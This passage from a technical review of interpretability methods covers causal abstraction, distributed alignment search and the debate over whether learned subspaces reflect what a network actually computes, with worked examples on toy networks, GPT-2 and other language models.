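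Varying the dose helps to interpret a joint ablation. If a later component's contribution changes steadily as the dose goes from +1 to −1, that component is probably already responding to the first one in ordinary runs. A sudden change at some dose suggests instead that a backup is switching on. If neither the output nor any later component responds across this range, that is much better evidence that the model doesn't use the signal being varied. But another component may carry a second copy of the same information, so the researcher still needs to try removing both copies together.

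Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for a model's most important components. Self-repair is usually partial, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so a search can still find the main ones. Self-repair is more likely to mislead when a component is near the cut-off for importance, or when a claim depends on a component having no effect at all.

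## Does matching an explicit algorithm settle the question?

Patching and ablation can show that a component matters, but the strongest of the four claims, mediation, is about how the network computes its answer. Causal abstraction can test such a claim. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network, they should still give the same answers.

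### Intervening on the algorithm and the network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. One algorithm for this has three steps:

1. V₁ = (w = x)
2. V₂ = (y = z)
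3. Answer = (V₁ = V₂)

Another algorithm stores only the identity of w and does everything else in one final step. Both give the right answer to every input, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary answers which one it follows.

Suppose we think part of a layer holds V₁. We run the network on a base input, but replace that part with the value it takes on a source input. We make the same swap in the algorithm, taking V₁ from the source and V₂ from the base.

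| Base | Source | Source's own answer | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | A, B, C, C | False | False | False |
| A, B, C, D | E, E, F, G | False | False | False |
| A, B, C, C | D, D, E, F | False | True | False |
| A, A, B, B | C, C, D, E | False | True | True |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. When True and False are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

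The table also shows why this is stronger evidence than a single patch. The swap in the top row changes the answer from True to False, as it should if this part of the network holds V₁. But the answer would also change to False if this part held the final answer, because the source's answer is False. The bottom two rows distinguish these explanations, since a part that held the final answer would produce False in both. The bottom row also tests a prediction that nothing will change, which a search for large effects would miss.

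Let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Under the full definition, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the IIA.

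### Distributed alignment search

A variable may not correspond to any particular group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with True coded as 1 and False as 0. Its two hidden neurons hold the input (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers True if their values add up to more than 1.8.

The neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Taking p from the source should make the answer True. But if we copy only the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers False. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate from the source, and rotate back, the neurons hold (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers True. So the network follows the algorithm, but its variables lie along directions tilted relative to the neurons.

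Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap in a form equivalent to

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

Here R is the rotation, I leaves a vector unchanged, and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation ĥ therefore takes k rotated coordinates from the source and the others from the base. If k = 1 and q is the direction that R maps to the first coordinate, this becomes

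ĥ = h_base + [q·(h_source − h_base)] q

To find R, the researcher generates N swaps and uses the algorithm to work out the right answer cᵢ after each one. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

L(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, ĥᵢ)

where xᵢ is the base input and p is the probability that the network assigns to cᵢ after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher also has to choose the layer and k, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many dimensions to swap.

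Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the matching puzzle. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the three-step algorithm in the first layer, while the best assignment to groups of neurons reached 73%. For the algorithm that stores only w, DAS stayed close to 50%. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps DAS trained on, so they don't show how well the rotation works on new swaps.

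Their second experiment shows that even a perfect score can be misleading about what a subspace represents. They used a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". But a further rotation split most of this subspace's effect into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97–98%. The network had stored the two words, and swapping both also swaps the relation between them. The same kind of check on the matching puzzle gave an IIA of about 50%, so that network seems to have stored the relation itself.

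### Why unrestricted maps make the test trivial

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any such map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the task, provided that:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
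- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare dimension in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second one, if we ignore rounding.

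The proof builds the map in two stages. The first gives every ordinary activation new coordinates, chosen so that each one alone identifies the whole activation. Every coordinate therefore contains enough information to work out any variable in the algorithm.

A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, which usually gives a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map in the proof can send this combination to any unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer after the swap. If that answer is False, for example, the map can use any unused activation that makes the network answer False. An unused activation is always available because there are only countably many combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to each answer.

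The match is perfect because the map contains the algorithm's answers, so it isn't evidence of how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, and point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

They therefore tried to learn more flexible maps, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the matching puzzle, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. With the more flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. Even a network with random weights reached an IIA of more than 80%.

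They also tested language models from the Pythia family on the indirect object task, using an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases. Flexible maps can therefore mislead more widely in practice than the proof implies.

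A further experiment works as a positive control because the experimenters knew which algorithm each network had learned. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always have the same value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first formula and another to store those of the second. With rotations, the IIA was close to perfect for the formula each network had learned, and about 75% and 65% for the other formula. With flexible maps, the difference almost vanished. Rotations could therefore identify the right algorithm, but flexible maps could not.

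### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many formulas compute it, such as "(p or q) and not (p and q)" or "(p and not q) or (q and not p)".

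Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. The assignments involved no rotation, so complex maps don't explain the perfect scores.

Starting from the network instead of an algorithm also failed to identify a single explanation. Eighty-five parts of the network could each compute the function alone, and each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations.

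As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

The counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from added noise, a function of two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations, so few swaps could rule out a wrong algorithm. Language tasks allow many more swaps. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two locations as two conflicting explanations, though a network could hold copies of a variable in both places. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

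A set of experiments may identify only an *equivalence class*, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines as a group of hypotheses that those experiments can't tell apart. The paper compares this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% may still differ on swaps that nobody has tried. A high IIA is therefore more informative when the researcher also reports how rival algorithms score on swaps where the algorithms predict different answers.

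### Which maps should count?

In reply to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can match to it. The map gives an experimenter real control, because changing a variable has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour well.

Their example, based on the matching puzzle, is a device with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ records the final answer, which the device copies to its output. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so we can define V₁ = D₁ and V₂ = (D₁ = D₂) and describe the device as following the three-step algorithm.

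Intervening shows the weakness of this description. Changing D₁ alone does nothing, because the output depends only on D₂. Changing V₁ while keeping V₂ fixed changes the output as the algorithm predicts, but only because it requires us to flip D₂, which is the final answer.

On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, what a state represents depends on its role in an algorithm, so the choice of maps also affects claims about representation. If every map is acceptable, a network represents the variables of every algorithm that solves its task, and we learn very little from the claim that it represents the variables of a particular one.

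They would therefore judge an explanation mainly by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child solves the matching puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the two pairs and then comparing the results, they should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as they can tell "up" from "down". A map built around the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

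Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the complicated maps with reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, for which the IIA stayed near 50%, but Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps for the three-step algorithm and for the indirect object task. The difficulty of learning a map is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

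One could instead accept only linear maps, such as rotations. There is some reason to do so, because later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. Linear maps also did better in the experiments, where they distinguished the two formulas and their IIA on the indirect object task roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

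Some networks store information non-linearly. For example, some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols encode a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so a single line can hold the same symbol at several positions. A researcher who allows only rotations when matching such a network to an algorithm could wrongly conclude that it has no variable for position.

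Linear maps can also overfit. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions means setting 256 × 512 = 131,072 independent numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS could raise the IIA of an untrained network above chance when its hidden layer was much larger than its input. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. They lean towards linear maps in the indirect object case, but say they cannot justify this formally. The dispute resembles the earlier one about how flexible a probe should be.

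### Testing on new names and other attributes

Testing a map on new examples helps if they differ enough from the examples used to train it. In the main experiments on the indirect object task, the training and test data shared no sentences, but they did share names. Sutter and colleagues then used separate sets of names with the 410-million-parameter model. Even complex maps failed on the untrained network. On the trained network, complex maps still reached perfect IIA, and linear maps reached fairly high IIA. The earlier success on the untrained network had apparently depended on names seen in the map's training data.

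This is the best evidence in the dispute that a strict test can separate a real match from an artificial one, even with flexible maps. But it comes from one model and one task, and new names would not have helped with the two formulas, because both networks in that case solved the task.

Benchmarks such as RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, also require a swap to change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, if a swap gives Paris the country of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so copying everything about Tokyo would do well on the first part and badly on the second. The best method on Llama-2-7B was a version of DAS trained to meet both requirements.

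The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for finding an algorithm's variables across several tasks and models. DAS again did best. Sparse autoencoders learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features, and those features did no better than individual neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores, whereas sparse autoencoders learn without reference to the task. Its lead shows that it is good at finding subspaces that control a chosen variable, but a learned subspace can control the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

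Predicting what the model does without any intervention is a more independent test. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers may fail when the price is in Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they applied their existing algorithm to the new input.

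## Can a learned subspace give the right answer by a route the model does not use?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects a subspace where patching produces the answers an algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues argue that the model may not use such a subspace in its normal computation. A direction can combine two parts, one that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along either part alone would not change the answer, but patching along the combined direction can change it as the algorithm predicts.

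### A network with three hidden units

Their example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and reads them with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is

y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit is *disconnected*. It varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it cannot affect the output. The second unit is *dormant*. It is zero for every input, but changing it would change the output. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

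Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching along a unit vector v adds [v·(4, 0, 4)] v to the base values.

| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
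| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

For the sum of the first two units, v·(4, 0, 4) is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The extra 2 in the first unit does not change the output. The second unit rises from 0 to 2, and its weight of 2 adds 4 to the output. The third unit keeps its value of 1 from the base input.

The same calculation holds for any pair of inputs, so both directions would have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But patching along the sum produces the right answer only by setting the second unit to a value that no input produces.

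### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

In the indirect object circuit, the MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after the same layer, both at the last token. They patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but replacing the position signal should push the model towards "John". They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the patch reverses the preference on average. The test prompts used names, objects,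 places and a template that were absent from the training data.

They also split each direction into a connected part and a disconnected part. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later head, so there they counted a part as disconnected if the three name movers' queries don't read it.

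| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by almost half, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, as one would expect if that part supplied the position information and a nearly dormant part carried it to the output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

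Further checks support this explanation. The MLP's output originally varied little along the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, but after the patch it varied strongly along that direction with the name order. The problem also occurred with larger subspaces. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but only by 17% once the researchers separated the disconnected parts of its directions from the rest.

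In the most telling check, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction among the neurons of an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the layer's place between the two groups of heads.

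They argue that most MLPs in such a place will contain a direction like this. The MLP receives the position signal from the residual stream, so its neuron activations vary with that signal, including along disconnected directions. Its output matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, so some combination of neurons can write the position signal. The sum of these two directions works when patched, whatever the layer normally does.

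### How this explains fact editing

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them. The editing method ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For neuron activations u, the edit adds (b·u)a to the layer's output. Patching along v, with source activations u′, adds [v·(u′ − u)]Wv. Both interventions add a fixed vector, scaled by a dot product with one direction in activation space. A disconnected part of v can help recognise the subject of a fact without changing Wv, the fixed vector in the patch.

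Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction, which had similar effects in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention scored below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. ROME is meant to change the model, so using a dormant pathway isn't a fault in the edit.

They also trained DAS directions to replace one fact with another, such as changing the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. These often worked, but patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect. This experiment is weaker evidence, because they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

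### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the version of the Makelov et al. paper published at ICLR 2024.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part also rules out the third unit in the toy network, which everyone regards as genuine. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is disconnected, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction keeps 20% of its effect.

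However, this loss arises only because the remaining vector has length less than one. Subspace patching normally uses a vector of length one, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the parts. Rescaling removes the loss, although they expect it to make the loss larger. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives an output of 5.

The test still fails in the toy network, though in a different way. Removing the disconnected part from the sum of the first two units leaves the same rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so that direction passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit keeps. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part. GPT-2's MLP can write in 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there, and the toy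 calculation doesn't undermine the GPT-2 result.

Wu and colleagues are right that having a disconnected part is not a fault in itself. The toy network's hidden values vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first unit. In general, activations need not vary only in directions that later layers read, so even a good description of how a network encodes a property will usually include some disconnected variation.

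#### Does the choice of coordinates matter?

Another objection is that no set of coordinates has a special status. If we describe the toy network's first two units by their sum and difference, the network computes x − x + x. The sum carries one copy of x, the difference cancels it, and the third unit carries another copy. In these coordinates, patching along the sum changes a real copy of the input.

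Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They give another rotation in which the supposedly illusory direction is the only one that passes x to the output. In those coordinates, the third unit is a combination of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Nothing in the network's weights makes one description better than the other.

A transformer's division into components gives a reason to prefer one basis over another. Suppose the first two units belong to an MLP, and the third belongs to the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching both MLP units sets the activations to (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, even though patching only along the sum of the two units changes the output to 5. Rotating the basis within the MLP cannot change the effect of patching both units. Similarly, in GPT-2, patching the learned direction had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP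 had almost none.

This argument assumes that an MLP is a meaningful unit of explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and defend it by noting that MLPs and attention heads often do different jobs. They also acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals that both affect the output but cancel each other out, though they consider this unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating heads. The result with random weights also makes it hard to attribute the effect to something the layer learned.

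#### Was there an effect to explain?

Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and their earlier work with DAS on the language model Alpaca reached an IIA of about 85%. They object to measuring the percentage reduction in logit difference because it can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference between two names.

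The warning about the measure is fair, but the example is unlike the experiment. GPT-2's logit difference averaged about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so we shouldn't expect changing one component to flip most answers.

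The reply's results support them on this point. Wu and colleagues trained DAS separately on each attention head in layer 8. Every head had an IIA of 0%, including the two known to carry the position signal, and those two together reached less than 20%. A low IIA for a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component has no role.

The two groups agree about where the signal is. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 4% among the MLP's neurons and 0% at the MLP's input and output. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction as a representation of position, but not the direction in the toy network, which has an IIA of 100%.

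Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is valid. A direction trained on one pair of facts can match an uninteresting algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it may not work for any other pair. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on separate ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the indirect object task, so the criticism doesn't apply to that task.

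### Comparing a part with the whole

The strongest evidence against the MLP direction is that it had a much larger effect than the whole layer containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this into a general check by comparing learned subspaces with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a location and involves no training.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per small step along each coordinate. For a direction d of length one,

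effect of patching along d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

effect of whole-state patching ≈ w·Δ

The first-order approximation treats the rest of the network as linear over the range of the patch. If we divide the whole space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ. The effect of one part can therefore exceed the total only if the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number.

The toy network is linear, so the formulas are exact there. Patching changes the output as follows:

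| Perpendicular directions | Individual effects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third unit | 0, 0, 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the first two units, their difference, third unit | 4, −4, 4 | 4 |

A direction can do more than match the whole. The largest possible effect for one pair of inputs is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. Here w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), so the maximum is ½(4 + 12.65), or about 8.3. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching along it raises the output from 1 to 9.3, even though the source's own output is only 5. An objective that always rewards a larger output would prefer this direction to the third unit.

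If w and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole state does not change the output to first order, but patching only along the direction halfway between them does. This happens in the MLP part of the toy network, where the units change by (4, 0) and the output weights them by (0, 2). The formula gives a maximum effect of ½(0 + 2 × 4) = 4, which is the effect we found for the sum of the two units.

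### How far DAS exceeds the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included grammatical agreement, sentiment and indirect objects. Patching the subspace found by DAS, trained in the usual way with cross-entropy, had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of patching the whole state.

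The geometry predicts effects of this size. For tasks with two possible answers, the maximum effect is about ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, where θ is the angle between the average change in the activations and the direction that determines the answer. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. The angle was calculated before any training, and it predicted the measured maximum with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

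Alternatively, the whole state may also carry a second property that opposes the change. In the benchmark's agreement tasks, for instance, the two sentences could differ in the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs in which only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before, so the change of noun is not the cause.

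Testing on new examples doesn't reliably remove the excess either. On indirect object sentences with new templates, DAS had a larger effect than the whole state in all 13 cases with two names. In some other tasks, the excess disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template. A direction that works well on new sentences does generalise, but the model may not produce an effect of that size by itself.

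Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching inside the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these combinations, where the median excess was 0.14 times the total effect of changing the input.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43. These locations resemble the MLP in GPT-2 and the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues say interventions can activate.

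Much of the excess inside the network came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make a later head attend more to the patched position, even where patching the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, 58% of the total excess disappeared. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect under the same restriction.

### Changing only the objective

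Cross-entropy rewards any increase in the probability of the source's answer until that probability is close to 1. It doesn't penalise a direction for having a larger effect than the source activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore retrained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error, which penalises effects above or below a target.

At the last state before the output, they set the target to the effect of changing the whole input, and the median result was within 3.0% of that target. At locations inside the network, the same target still gave an excess, because a single location usually produces only part of the total effect. When they instead set the target at each location to the effect of patching the whole state there, the learned effects came close to it.

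This is good evidence that the objective causes most of the excess, since the models, tasks and starting directions stayed the same. It doesn't show that the new direction represents the variable the network uses, because many directions can produce the target effect.

Directions found without reference to the output are less prone to this problem. Inside the network, patching along the direction between two classes' average activations had about 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments with a similar argument, because its method divides activations into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible and doesn't search for a large patching effect. The paper also notes that it patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.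 That is a weaker safeguard, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found the excess in the residual stream too.

DAS's objective also affects how it compares with other methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS's published scores were typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. DAS therefore leads other methods partly because its objective favors larger effects. Benchmarks that count correct answers can hide this excess effect, because a patch that barely flips an answer scores the same as one that overshoots.

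Some published scores above 100% are not reliably above it. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b produced 109.8% of the change that swapping the input produced. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7% when they reran the code, but their 95% band ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes values below 100%.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same location:

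1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, try the location alone and together with one other region of the same layer, because the model may need both.
2. Divide the learned effect by this result. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
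3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each location.

For example, they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and swapped activations with those from a negative version. They also used a template with a sentence about a doctor followed by "I felt very". The table gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of swapping the whole input.

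| Location | DAS | Whole state | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | A large excess; fixing attention removes 89% of the DAS effect |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | An excess that doesn't depend on attention |
| "very" in the doctor template, layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0, at most 0.04 | No evidence that the network uses this location |

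"Cherished" at layer 10 has a larger effect than "sweet" at layer 8 under DAS, but a smaller one under whole-state patching. A map of the DAS effects alone would therefore make "cherished" look more important.

Whole-state patching can have no effect because two signals at the same location cancel out, so a null result doesn't prove that the network ignores them. The check also misses effects that require three or more regions together. The total effect of changing the input is not always an upper limit on effects inside the network. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at just the adjective and verb of a review produced about 120% of that effect at two layers.

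The size of an effect also does not identify what a direction represents. In the toy network, patching along the sum of the first two units has the same effect as patching the whole hidden layer, so a ratio of 1 between the two effects would not reveal the dormant unit. In GPT-2, patching along the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%), yet there is good evidence that the model uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads were the only components whose output along it differed between the two name orders. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

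## When do unnatural activations invalidate an intervention?

Interventions often put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In the toy network, for example, patching worked only by moving the dormant unit away from zero. This can invalidate an experiment, depending on whether later layers respond to whatever is unnatural about the state and on what the experimenter concludes from the result.

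### Why interventions leave the natural distribution

Suppose a network's natural activations all lie on a circle of radius r. If the base is (r, 0) and the source is (0, r), copying the second coordinate from the source gives (r, r), which lies √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Each coordinate's value occurs naturally, but no input produces the two together.

Grant and colleagues prove in general that swapping coordinates between points in a set always produces another point in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates meet this condition. Natural activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because properties correlate in real text. DAS has the same problem, except that the box would have to line up with its rotated coordinates. For any other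 convex shape, the theorem shows that some swaps produce points outside it, but not how many or whether this matters.

To see how far real interventions stray, Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move one set of points to turn it into another. They subtracted the distance they got when comparing natural activations with each other. All three methods they tested exceeded this baseline:

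- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average activations. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts.
- For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructed activations with natural ones at layer 25 of the same model.
- For DAS, they compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones, using the model from an earlier DAS study.

These distances show that all three methods diverge, but not which divergence is worst for an experiment, because they depend on the scale of each model's activations. Steering can diverge much further. In two cases in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the median natural change.

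Whole-state patching inserts a complete natural activation, but the rest of the network still runs on the base input, so the combination can be unnatural. To study how a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the effect of corrupting a component in a clean run with that of restoring it in a corrupted run. They proved that the two effects can differ more when the runs' activations are further apart. For agreement sentences that differed in one word, the two measurements ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.51 for indirect object prompts that differed more, and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 Medium. This is another reason to choose a base and source that differ as little as possible.

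### Harmless and pernicious divergence

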